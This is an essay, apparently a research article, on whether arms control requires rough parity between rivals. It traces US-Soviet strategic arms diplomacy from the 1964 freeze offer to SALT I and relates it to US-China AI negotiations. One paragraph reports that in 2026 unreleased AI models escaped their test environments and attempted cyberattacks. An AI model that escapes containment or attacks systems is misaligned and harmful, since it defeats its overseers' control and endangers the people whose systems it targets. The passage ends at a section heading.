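# Is rough parity a precondition for arms control? US–Soviet strategic limits and the US–China gap in AI

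## What does it mean to say that arms control needs parity?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit their military capabilities. The best-known examples are the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first to restrain both countries' long-range forces was SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and reached in May 1972. The United States had first proposed a freeze eight years earlier, but the Soviet Union, then far behind, turned it down. By the time talks opened in 1969, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in some kinds of weapon. Officials and scholars have drawn a general lesson from that sequence, known as the parity thesis, that rivals will not accept binding limits until they are roughly equal in what the limits cover. If the thesis holds for artificial intelligence, where the United States leads China, negotiated limits may have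 to wait until China catches up.

### What counts as arms control

Larsen's *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002) defines arms control broadly as any agreement among states to regulate some part of their military capability or potential. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* helped to found the field, wrote that it should make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less expensive to prepare for. Neither account mentions equality. Of the other early definitions that Michael Krepon collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Henry Kissinger's comes closest to requiring parity. He wrote of an "equilibrium" between retaliatory forces, but his precondition was only that both sides should work towards forces that could survive an attack. Since the founders of the field did not make parity part of the definition of arms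 control, the parity thesis is an empirical claim about when states sign agreements, and it could be false.

To test whether arms control needs parity, we need a narrower definition of arms control than Larsen's. Here it means agreed limits on capabilities, which each side accepts because the other does too. Advocates of disarmament want fewer weapons, or none, because they think weapons cause wars. Arms controllers want safety, and Larsen points out that they may even agree to increase some weapons if doing so would make a crisis less dangerous.

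Export controls fall outside the definition because one side imposes them. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips limit China's computing power without its consent, and they don't limit what the American government can build. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* states that "unilateral arms control is an oxymoron." Larsen's definition is broader and includes informal steps that the other side reciprocates, such as the American and Soviet nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992, but export controls don't meet that definition either. The leading side could offer to relax them as part of a bargain, but then the bargain would be the arms control, and relaxing the export controls would be a concession made to secure it.

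Hotlines and declarations of principle rest on consent, but they don't limit capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recounts. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The Council's analysis treats that promise as sensible but a poor model for harder agreements, because limits on AI development would require China to give something up. Agreements of this kind are weak evidence for or against the need for parity, because a weaker state gives up very little by joining them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also of 1963, is harder to square with a need for parity, because it restrained both superpowers when the United States was well ahead. However, it restricted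 nuclear tests and did not limit the size of their forces.

### The weapons

A strategic delivery vehicle is a long-range missile or bomber that can carry nuclear weapons to the other superpower's territory. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are launched from land. Most sat in underground silos in this period, which an enemy could target because silos cannot move. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are much harder to find and so more likely to survive a surprise attack. Bombers are slower than missiles and have to get past air defences, but each can carry several weapons and a government can call them back.

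The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), which American officials prepared ahead of the talks, estimated that in the middle of that year the Soviet Union would have 1,046 to 1,056 ICBM launchers against 1,054 American ones. It would have only 204 to 220 SLBM launchers against 656, and 140 to 150 heavy bombers against 581, so whether the two sides had parity depended on which weapons were compared.

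A warhead is a nuclear explosive and the casing that carries it down to its target. When each missile carried one warhead, the number of missiles gave a fair idea of how many targets they could strike. The MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) made missile counts a poor guide, because it let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A side could now multiply its warheads without adding missiles.

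An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The Soviet Union had a limited one around Moscow, and the United States was planning a larger one, Safeguard, with up to twelve sites. Strategists worried that these defences might undermine second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could still do unacceptable damage in return. A state with a secure second-strike force can deter a rival that has many more weapons. The NSSM-28 study calculated that a nuclear war in 1970 would kill at least 100 million people on each side, whichever side struck first, and concluded that neither had much reason to start one. A good enough missile defence could change that by reducing the damage from retaliation, as could accurate MIRVs by destroying missiles in their silos.

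### From the freeze offer to SALT I

In January 1964, at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, American diplomats proposed that the two sides "explore a verified freeze" on the number and characteristics of their offensive and defensive strategic nuclear vehicles (reprinted in Russian Life, 2007). The Soviet government declined. On 27 January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to propose talks on limiting offensive and defensive missile launchers. Kosygin agreed in principle a month later, and the two men discussed the subject that year at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviet government then stalled for more than a year. American officials later wrote in the NSSM-28 study that they could not fully explain the delay, though they saw signs of opposition from the Soviet military.

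On 1 July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate, and the Soviet side offered to begin in Geneva on 30 September. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and Washington never formally answered the offer.

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and the talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* traces the main quarrel of the next eighteen months. Moscow wanted an agreement on ABMs alone, which would have left its missile programme free to continue, and formally proposed one in December 1970. Nixon and Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, refused to limit defences without some limit on offensive missiles. The two governments announced a compromise on 20 May 1971. On 26 May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met in Moscow and signed the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and the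 Interim Agreement, which froze the number of land- and submarine-based ballistic missile launchers for five years but allowed some old launchers to be replaced with new submarine ones (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*).

### Three versions of the parity thesis

The idea that arms control needs parity is as old as the SALT talks. Shortly before they opened, TIME's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* reported that advocates of arms control inside the Nixon administration thought Moscow was seeking parity to avoid negotiating from weakness. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, believed that the strategic gap had closed and that this would make restraint easier. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *SALT II*, also attributes the American decision to take part in the talks to the arrival of parity.

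These people did not all mean the same thing by "parity." In the Pentagon history, parity exists when each side could absorb a devastating first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in reply. A country can meet that standard with far fewer weapons than its rival. Morriss (1990), in *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control*, means approximate equivalence between the forces themselves, whatever their composition. A working definition of rough parity has to allow for both meanings. Under such a definition, neither side has an advantage large enough to matter politically or militarily, though their forces differ in kind and number.

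In its strong version, the thesis is that there can be no limits without equality. Morriss argues for it outright. Surveying Russian and Soviet policy from 1899 to 1987, he concludes that parity was "the necessary condition" for Moscow to sign, and that a Soviet Union that felt inferior would talk while it built up its forces. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from the spring of 2026, carries the idea over to AI: if nuclear history is a guide, no credible conversation on governance and control will be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. (The essay nonetheless recommends that Washington use the interval to seek agreement on some stabilising principles, which the strong version permits so long as nobody mistakes them for limits.)

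One binding agreement between clearly unequal rivals would refute the claim that arms control needs parity. But Morriss allows forces of quite different composition to count as equal, so a defender of the claim could look at any signed agreement and decide afterwards that the two sides must have been equivalent. A fair test requires deciding how to measure equality before looking at who signed.

In the trajectory version, a laggard, meaning the side behind in the capability under discussion, refuses limits as long as it expects to catch up at a bearable cost. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study comes close to this view when it attributes the instability of the 1960s to an unbalanced relationship in which each side could also try to improve its position. On this view, a laggard might sign because it has closed the gap, because it has given up hope of closing it, or because the race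 has become too expensive.

The Soviet record from 1964 to 1972 fits both the strong and trajectory versions, so it cannot settle which is right on its own. Moscow refused when it was behind and had room to catch up, and negotiated when it was nearly level. A better test would be a state that was still far behind and saw no affordable way to catch up. Such a state should refuse if the strong version is right, but may well sign if the trajectory version is right. The trajectory version alone does not explain why a state that has been gaining for years would stop at equality, and the Soviet Union was still adding missiles quickly while the talks went on. Cost, or fear of the other side's next programme, must be part of the explanation.

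In the narrow version, the two sides need to be equal only in what the agreement counts. A state that was weaker overall could accept a limit on something in which it was equal, so much would depend on what the negotiators chose to count. SALT I gives this version mixed support. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement counted missile launchers and allowed the Soviet Union more of them, but it did not count warheads or bombers, in which the United States led.

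All three versions may be too strong. The NSSM-28 study held that a proposal would be negotiable only if each side saw it as serving its own security and kept what it considered an acceptable deterrent. For an agreement to last, the study added, each side had to be confident of "maintaining its relative position". That position need not be equal. If the study was right, the side that is behind needs enough capability to feel safe and some assurance that it will not fall further behind, and it could have both without parity.

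### Why either side might refuse

A freeze keeps the weaker side behind and makes any attempt to catch up a violation. Soviet leaders had faced this problem before SALT. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control when only the United States had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which discusses the plan in relation to AI agreements, notes that Moscow rejected it as an inequitable attempt to preserve an American advantage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect Beijing to reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. A limit that expires, or one that lets the weaker side build up to a common ceiling, should be easier to accept than an open-ended freeze. But a country that expects to fall further behind has a reason to want limits soon. The National Institute for Public Policy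 (2026), an American defence think tank, similarly argues that China favours arms control for AI partly because it knows it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat.

A leader that accepts limits gives up a freedom it can use now in exchange for the laggard's promise not to build things in the future. It may want limits only if they preserve its lead. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes "advantage" as a long-standing aim of arms control, which states pursue by placing stricter limits on an adversary or by limiting equally a technology that would help the adversary more. A laggard fears such terms. American officials also talk about keeping a lead in AI: "We want to make sure that we keep that lead," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. The officials of 1969 gave two reasons why a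 leader might still bargain. They thought attempts to gain a significant advantage would be futile where the rival had the technology and industry to cancel it out. They also warned that the American MIRV programme might be a "wasting negotiating asset", because an offer to suspend it would win less in return as flight tests went on.

The question has come up again because in 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most capable AI models, after some unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A slowdown that bound only American companies would give Chinese ones time to catch up, so proposals for a binding limit soon turn into proposals for a deal with Beijing. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was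 possible.

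## Why did Moscow reject the American freeze offer of 1964?

As the United States prepared for the 1964 session of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) tried and failed to win support for a 30 per cent cut in nuclear delivery vehicles, with no cut in conventional forces. The debate led to a more modest proposal to freeze both sides at their existing levels. The government approved the freeze proposal just before the committee reconvened on 21 January, according to the agency's official history, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*.

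The freeze was one of sixteen possible US proposals listed in a memorandum that McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, had sent to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara earlier that month. Bundy wanted to present the United States as "a nation which believes that the way to begin is to begin". Someone wrote "emphasis" by hand beside the freeze, which was number fifteen, and "No" beside number sixteen, a halt to all arms production.

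### What the freeze covered

In his message, Johnson asked the two superpowers and their allies only to explore a freeze. Ten days later William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), explained the proposal to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC). The freeze would hold the numbers of long-range missiles and bombers constant. Each side could build a new missile only to replace one it had destroyed, and could test-fire a suitable number of missiles without warheads to check that they still worked. Neither could develop or deploy a significantly new type of strategic vehicle. Foster thought this limit on quality might matter more than the limit on numbers, because it would end the race to build better vehicles for bigger warheads.

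He also insisted that the freeze include ABM systems, and said that leaving them out would be destabilising and unacceptable. A side that kept building defences while missile numbers were frozen could have weakened its rival's deterrent.

Because inspectors would monitor production, the detailed plan that the American ambassador Clare Timberlake presented in August did not require them to count existing missiles, a sticking point in earlier talks. Each government would declare its main factories and test sites for monitoring, and a set number of spot checks elsewhere would guard against hidden ones. The spot checks remained a problem because, when discussing the 1962 general disarmament plans, Soviet negotiators had accepted inspection of declared factories but refused to let anyone look for undeclared ones.

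Foster compared the freeze with the agreements to keep weapons out of Antarctica and nuclear weapons out of orbit. These were weak precedents, because neither side had a lead in those places to preserve. The 1963 test ban was a better one. Foster quoted an American expert's view that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the treaty would leave little room for either country to progress. But Foster explained that the United States accepted that limit mainly because it felt no need for such weapons.

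### The American debate

Foster's speech made the offer sound more settled than it was. The Committee of Principals, where the heads of the relevant departments and agencies decided arms control policy, argued over every detail. ACDA was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on American intelligence instead of inspectors. The members never specified how many on-site inspections they would demand, partly to keep room to negotiate and partly because they could not agree.

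The State Department's *Summary of Actions* lists four questions still open in June: how to control launchers, how far to limit research and prototype testing, which ABM systems to include, and whether spot checks needed aerial surveillance. The committee also discussed the risk that verifying a freeze would compromise intelligence sources.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out their position in a paper called "Basic Elements of a Freeze". The State Department's volume of official documents, *Arms Control and Disarmament*, reports that the paper could not be found, so the Chiefs' exact conditions are uncertain. At the June meeting their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, gave their views on which missile components to control, and the committee decided against adding guidance systems and re-entry vehicles to the list.

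The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected to an earlier plan for delivery vehicles because it would "trade off our strategic nuclear superiority" for virtually no Soviet concession. A freeze would have kept that superiority, which may be why it survived when the 30 per cent cut did not. A companion offer would have stopped the production of nuclear material for weapons. The Chiefs warned that the American lead in stocks would narrow after 1965 and that a halt might then no longer suit the United States. By that reasoning, a halt helped the United States most while its lead was large, and Soviet planners could have reached the same conclusion.

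ACDA's history suggests that American officials expected a negotiation of three or four years rather than a refusal. They were counting on that delay because they wanted to protect the multilateral force (MLF), a proposed NATO nuclear force under shared allied control, and thought it could be set up before anyone signed a freeze. They also put off deciding whether to tie the freeze to the halt in nuclear material production until the Soviet side showed an interest in either. Bundy's memorandum shows a concern with how the United States would look, but officials would have had little reason to spend months arguing over launchers and spot checks if everyone had thought the offer was only for show.

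### The ratio it would have fixed

Estimates in the International Institute for Strategic Studies' *Military Balance* series put the two forces in 1964 at roughly these levels:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 830 | 200 | 4.2 to 1 |
| SLBMs | 415 | 120 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Long-range bombers | 630 | 190 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Total | 1,875 | 510 | 3.7 to 1 |

The Soviet position was worse than the table suggests, because most Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that the submarines would have had to come close to the American coast to fire them. The ratio would have depended on the date of the agreement, but it would not have been near equality on any plausible date in the next year or two.

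The timing also suited Washington. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, had advised Johnson to stretch out production of the last 150 missiles in a planned force of 950 Minuteman ICBMs. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* acknowledges that Congress and the public might object to the first military budget without a further build-up in strategic forces. Under a freeze, the United States would have given up the last part of a programme that its officials were thinking of slowing down, whereas the Soviet Union would have given up the whole build-up that brought it level in ICBMs by 1969.

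### The Soviet answer

The chief Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, attacked the freeze at Geneva on 12 March, according to *Soviet Attack On Missile Freeze Plan* (1964), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. He called the proposal an excuse to concentrate on medium-range and tactical weapons. He said it would not start disarmament, because it left the "enormous" stockpiles of delivery vehicles untouched, and it would not affect the Polaris missiles the United States was supplying to Britain.

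Some of the Soviet criticism was fair. The freeze left out shorter-range weapons, which mattered a good deal to a country with American bases near its borders. Soviet delegates also complained that it would permit the MLF, as the United States intended.

On 9 April the Canadian delegate, E. L. M. Burns, asked why Tsarapkin should object to the freeze as "control without disarmament" (ENDC, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighty-Second Meeting*, 1964). Tsarapkin had used that phrase about a British plan for observation posts against surprise attack. In March, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told an American official that the traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". He was responding to an offer to let inspectors into closed nuclear plants, not to the freeze, but his remark is evidence of the general Soviet position.

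The Soviet bloc did not reject every kind of freeze. Zemla, the Czechoslovak delegate, said of freezes on 26 March that "we do not oppose them a priori". ACDA's historians wrote that the Soviet side generally reserved judgement until Timberlake presented the inspection plan in August, though this is hard to reconcile with Tsarapkin's speech in March. The British minister Peter Thomas told Parliament on 28 July that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964).

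Moscow submitted its own proposals in a memorandum to the conference, which called for withdrawing foreign troops from other countries' territory, cutting military budgets, eliminating bombers and banning the spread of nuclear weapons, including through the MLF. Eliminating bombers would have removed an American advantage, since the United States had more than three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union. The Americans offered instead to destroy equal numbers of two ageing medium bombers, the American B-47 and the Soviet Tu-16. The Egyptian delegate, Hassan, thought both types could safely be considered obsolete between the great powers.

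For missiles, the Soviet alternative was the "nuclear umbrella", a plan that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had developed since 1962. The two countries would keep a limited number of missiles during part of a general disarmament process and destroy the rest. Gromyko did not specify the number, but a small, equal limit would have eliminated the American lead at once. In September, Czechoslovakia's delegate was still defending the plan against Western objections in the ENDC debates on delivery vehicles.

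### Inferiority, secrecy or principle?

Soviet diplomats presented their refusal as a matter of principle. Thomas Wolfe, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described the doctrine behind it in *Soviet Influences on an Arms Control Environment* (October 1964). He explained that Soviet writers used "arms control" as a term of abuse for Western schemes to make the arms race respectable and to spy under the cover of inspection. But ideology alone cannot explain the refusal, because Moscow did not apply the principle consistently. Burns pointed out that it supported a Polish plan to freeze nuclear weapons in central Europe, which also involved control without disarmament. He concluded that the Soviet Union would accept such control when a measure was "clearly to its advantage". Burns was arguing the Western case, but his example is a good one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had also offered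 two or three inspections a year during the test ban talks before withdrawing the offer.

The case for secrecy is stronger. Halpern (1964), in *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament*, a CIA working paper finished six days before Tsarapkin's speech, counted secrecy among the main Soviet advantages and strained resources among the main disadvantages. Khrushchev had used secrecy to claim missile strength he did not have, and had demanded political concessions on that basis. "With equal strength, there must be equal rights," he argued in July 1961. American spokesmen discredited the claim that September by lowering their public estimates of Soviet ICBMs and announcing a clear American lead. Having claimed equality, the Soviet government could hardly object in Geneva that a freeze would keep it behind. So we can infer little about how much inferiority mattered from the absence of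 that objection in Soviet speeches.

By 1964 Moscow could no longer hide the broad strategic balance from Washington. ACDA's historians described American intelligence on strategic forces as excellent, and Khrushchev had remarked that both sides could photograph each other from satellites. But inspectors inside Soviet factories would have learned things that satellite photographs could not show. Moscow rejected the halt in nuclear material partly because it might reveal the size of Soviet stocks, which were much smaller than the American ones, and endanger Soviet security. This objection is the best evidence that secrecy and inferiority were connected, since a weaker side has more to lose when its rival learns exactly how weak it is.

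ACDA concluded that the Soviet Union "was not willing to accept measures which preserved U.S. nuclear superiority." The historians worked from the agency's files, so this is an American inference from Soviet behaviour. The inference fits the Soviet counter-proposals well, because eliminating bombers or keeping only a few missiles would have erased American leads that a freeze would have kept.

Halpern argued in his paper that Khrushchev found his markedly inferior position politically inadequate but had rejected a crash programme to escape it. He might therefore turn to arms control, at least to stop the gap from widening. On that view, a freeze should have had some appeal. But Halpern also expected Moscow to want limits that left it free to compete in fields it chose, such as ABMs, and the American proposal would have frozen ABMs and barred new types of missile. Even a Soviet leadership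 worried about falling further behind had reason to refuse those terms.

One piece of evidence counts against the explanation that Moscow refused because it was behind. Tsarapkin privately hinted that something might be done about a freeze if the Americans dropped their inspection demands. He made no proposal, so he may have been testing what Washington would give up. But if he meant it, inspection was a bigger obstacle than the ratio, because a freeze without inspectors would have fixed the same unequal numbers.

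Khrushchev's fall from power in October came too late to explain the refusal, because the Geneva session had already gone into recess on 17 September, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Johnson's closing message. Disagreement inside Moscow may have mattered earlier. Halpern saw signs that Soviet military leaders opposed some of Khrushchev's arms limitation schemes, and he suggested that negative Soviet behaviour at Geneva might partly reflect indecision at home. Washington had not given up on talks, and by 23 November, according to ACDA, Foster was drawing up subjects to raise with the new Soviet leaders.

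## Did parity bring Moscow to the table in 1969?

Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, who took over from Khrushchev, showed little interest in arms limits at first. In February 1965 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi. By August the American ambassador in Moscow was reporting a Soviet "freeze" on relations, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Johnson renewed his offer of a missile freeze in January 1966 and let his diplomats explore reductions in private, but according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviets were "still not interested".

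Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly. The year-end figures below come from Robert Norris and Thomas Cochran's *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1990). Norris and Cochran relied mostly on American government documents and regarded their Soviet figures as tentative, so small differences from other counts do not mean much.

| End of year | US ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs as share of US | US SLBMs | Soviet SLBMs |
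|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 20% | 320 | 72 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 26% | 384 | 75 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 33% | 560 | 78 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 67% | 656 | 87 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 86% | 656 | 138 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 100% | 656 | 221 |

The biggest jump came in 1967, when the Soviet Union added 368 ICBMs and the United States added 50. The American force then stopped growing. The Soviet Union fell further behind at sea until 1967, and in 1969 it still had only a third as many missiles at sea as the United States. With bombers included, the Soviet force was about two-thirds the size of the American one when the talks opened.

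### From invitation to talks

In November 1966 McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was beginning to deploy ABMs. Johnson was under pressure to build an American system. In January 1967 he wrote to Kosygin proposing talks on a stable balance that each side could verify as far as possible "by our national means", which meant satellites and other intelligence. Unlike the 1964 offer, this one did not depend on inspectors.

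Kosygin agreed to exchange views if the talks covered offensive as well as defensive weapons. A day later Gromyko gave the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, a statement accusing Washington of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. Gromyko thought the way out was "equally to ensure the security of each side" by cutting offensive vehicles to strictly limited numbers. He complained about Soviet inferiority much more plainly than Tsarapkin had in Geneva in 1964.

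Gromyko had a point. Two weeks later Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy at ACDA, told his colleagues that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs and the Soviet Union ahead in ABMs and shorter-range missiles. But in the message Thompson delivered on 23 March, the United States conceded the principle that limits should protect both sides and should not "freeze an advantage to one or the other side". Thompson proposed starting talks in Moscow on 12 April, but the Soviet government did not reply.

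At Glassboro in June, Johnson repeatedly asked Kosygin for a time and a place for talks. The State Department's executive secretary, Read, summarised the exchanges in *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*. Kosygin blamed world tension on offensive weapons, not ABMs, and was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Johnson and McNamara assured him they wanted to limit both. Kosygin then said they should first discuss Vietnam and the Middle East, where Israel had just defeated its Arab neighbours.

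In September McNamara announced a light ABM system, mainly to meet a future Chinese threat. Around the same time American officials drafted an offer to cut US ICBMs to the Soviet number if Moscow reduced its submarine and shorter-range missiles to 656, but the government took no formal action on it.

Moscow agreed in June 1968 to announce strategic arms talks. Johnson had suggested on 2 May that the two governments do so during the United Nations debate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. On 21 June Kosygin wrote that he hoped for a more concrete exchange of views "before long". Johnson proposed announcing the talks on 1 July, the day the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June, according to the State Department.

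In mid-August the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, approved the letter in which Kosygin (1968) offered to open the talks in September and suggested announcing the date on 22 August (*Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*). Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, so the Politburo seems to have thought it could have both the invasion and the talks.

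Washington postponed its announcement, but Soviet leaders remained interested. They welcomed Johnson's suggestion of a summit on missiles, and in mid-November his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, reported that Moscow was "clearly ready to go". Nixon, who had just won the presidential election, let Soviet officials know that he objected to holding a summit before he took office. On 20 January 1969, Inauguration Day, the Soviet Foreign Ministry declared that it was ready to discuss limits on strategic arms. Nixon's officials began a long review of their position, and the talks did not open until November.

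### Achieved or expected parity?

The talks therefore opened with equal ICBM numbers in November 1969 partly because they had been delayed. Without the invasion, they would probably have opened in September 1968, when the Soviet Union had fewer than 909 ICBMs against 1,054 for the United States, at most a fifth as many submarine missiles and about a third as many bombers. Pentagon figures for that month put the Soviet total at 1,100 warheads and the American total at 4,200. If Moscow had been willing to talk only after reaching parity, it should have waited.

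Some observers thought at the time that the Soviet Union had reached parity. On the day of the announcement, the ABC correspondent Bill Downs (1968), in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, reported unofficial Washington estimates, which were too high, that the Soviet Union had equalled or even overtaken the American ICBM force. He concluded that the Kremlin would never have agreed to negotiate otherwise.

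The dates fit expected parity better than actual parity. Soviet leaders could see that the American ICBM force had stopped growing, and they knew how many silos of their own were under construction. By mid-1968 they could expect to draw level in ICBMs within about eighteen months. The same reasoning may explain why they ignored the American proposal of March 1967, when they had well under two-thirds as many ICBMs as the United States and the gap had only begun to close quickly.

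The Soviets also gave up very little by agreeing to talk. The freeze proposed in 1964 would have stopped their build-up, but the talks did not, and the Soviet ICBM force grew to 1,361 by the end of 1970 while the diplomats met. In May 1969 Dobrynin told Thompson that the position prepared for the 1968 talks had set out general principles and no specifics (*Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, a collection of State Department documents). This episode is consistent with Morriss's strong version of the parity thesis, because he expected a Soviet Union that felt inferior to talk while it built up its forces. When Moscow accepted limits in 1972, it was well ahead in ICBMs. Its 1968 decision to talk is evidence about when a lagging country will negotiate, which may be years before it is willing to sign an agreement.

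Soviet testimony supports the view that Moscow cared about equality, but not that it had already achieved it. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in later strategic arms talks, quotes his fellow negotiator Roland Timerbaev. Timerbaev recalled that the United States had "a huge advantage in offensive weapons" when the talks began, which was why Moscow wanted to limit them.

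At a 1994 conference of former officials, Dobrynin said that Soviet diplomats discussed "the balance of weaponry" and not the balance of interests, according to the published proceedings, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch 1994). If the Americans had more missiles, he said, the Soviet side would insist on its position "until we reach the same level". He was speaking of Soviet diplomacy in general and admitted to exaggerating. He also said that he had known little about the real military balance, so his account is good evidence of how Soviet diplomats bargained but poor evidence of what the Politburo calculated in June 1968.

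Dobrynin's conversation with Thompson in May 1969 is closer to the event. Dobrynin asked whether the United States would "go for parity or insist upon superiority", and how it would define strategic weapons. Thompson, giving his personal view, thought it would be foolish to seek parity in every category and expected Washington to aim for an overall balance. Dobrynin remarked that aircraft were not very important in the present situation, a view that favored the Soviet side because it had far fewer bombers. So nearly a year after agreeing to talk, the Soviet government still did not know whether Washington would accept it as an equal.

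### Other reasons to talk

Kosygin blamed the delay on Vietnam and the Middle East. These wars surely made a public deal with Washington awkward, but Soviet leaders made exceptions when they wanted to. They negotiated a treaty on outer space during the worst of the freeze, and the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, believed they did so because they could not afford an arms race there. Neither conflict was settled when Moscow agreed to talks in June 1968, although peace talks on Vietnam had opened in Paris the month before.

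The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains the exact date of the announcement. Article VI commits the parties to negotiate towards ending the nuclear arms race, and Nazarkin thinks the two governments deliberately announced their talks on the day they signed. They were asking other countries to give up nuclear weapons for good and needed to offer something in return. But a promise to negotiate would have been enough for that, so the treaty does not explain why Moscow was still pressing for talks the following January.

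*The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, a chapter of the book *Three and a Half Powers*, points out that satellites made on-site inspection, the old sticking point, less important. But they did not give Moscow a reason to negotiate. In May 1966 Fisher sent Johnson a plan, with a draft letter to Kosygin, for an 18-month freeze on new launchers for ABMs and fixed land-based missiles, which each side would verify by its own means. The plan would have been a good test of how much satellites mattered, but the White House meeting to consider it never happened. Nobody found out whether Moscow would have accepted a freeze without inspectors when it had about a third as many ICBMs as the United States. The nearest substitute for that test is the proposal of March 1967, which also required no inspectors and got no answer.

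There is little evidence on whether cost brought Moscow to the talks. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), a Western assessment of Soviet missile defence, suggested that Moscow might be sensitive to warnings of a new arms race, since its earlier claims of missile strength had mainly provoked an American build-up that left it worse off. In 1969 Dobrynin complained that Soviet leaders were disturbed by American press reports that economic pressure had made them eager for talks. They had ordered him not to raise the subject himself. A government under economic pressure would probably have reacted the same way, but the missile programme, which added 308 ICBMs in 1970, shows little sign of such pressure. *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente* dates the economic worries to the second half of that year, which would make cost a better explanation for the 1972 agreement than for the decision to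 start talking.

China pushed Soviet policy both away from Washington and toward it. In 1965 American analysts thought that Moscow was taking a harder line with Washington because it was competing with Beijing for the loyalty of militant communist parties. By 1969 the Soviet Union and China were in a border crisis, and Dobrynin asked Thompson whether the Chinese problem would affect the American position in the talks. The crisis came too late to explain the decision of June 1968, but it may have affected the opening date, since the Helsinki talks began only after Soviet and Chinese officials had started negotiating over the border.

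The prospect of American missile defences is the strongest of these rival explanations, although Soviet leaders were slow to see the danger. Dobrynin recalled in his memoirs that Foster suggested over lunch in January 1964 that both countries give up large ABM systems, which Foster thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Moscow was already building its own. Nazarkin sums up the Soviet view at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral", and Kosygin still held this view in February 1967, when he told reporters in London that defensive systems prevented deaths. Nazarkin writes that American arguments eventually reached Soviet leaders, but he does not say when. McNamara's announcement may have been more persuasive than his arguments, since Moscow agreed to talk nine months later.

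Missile defence and expected parity are compatible explanations. The Soviet Union was paying for more than a thousand ICBMs, and an American ABM system could have reduced their value just as the last of them entered service. The United States was also developing MIRVs, which threatened to reopen the gap in warheads. Soviet leaders could therefore expect to match the United States in launchers soon without being confident that overall strategic parity would last, which gave them a reason to start talks before they had caught up.

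The later change in the Soviet position fits this reading. In 1967, when the Soviet Union was behind in missiles, Kosygin refused to discuss defences alone. By December 1970, when the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States and was worried about the American Safeguard system, Moscow was asking to discuss defences alone.

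## Why did Washington accept the loss of superiority?

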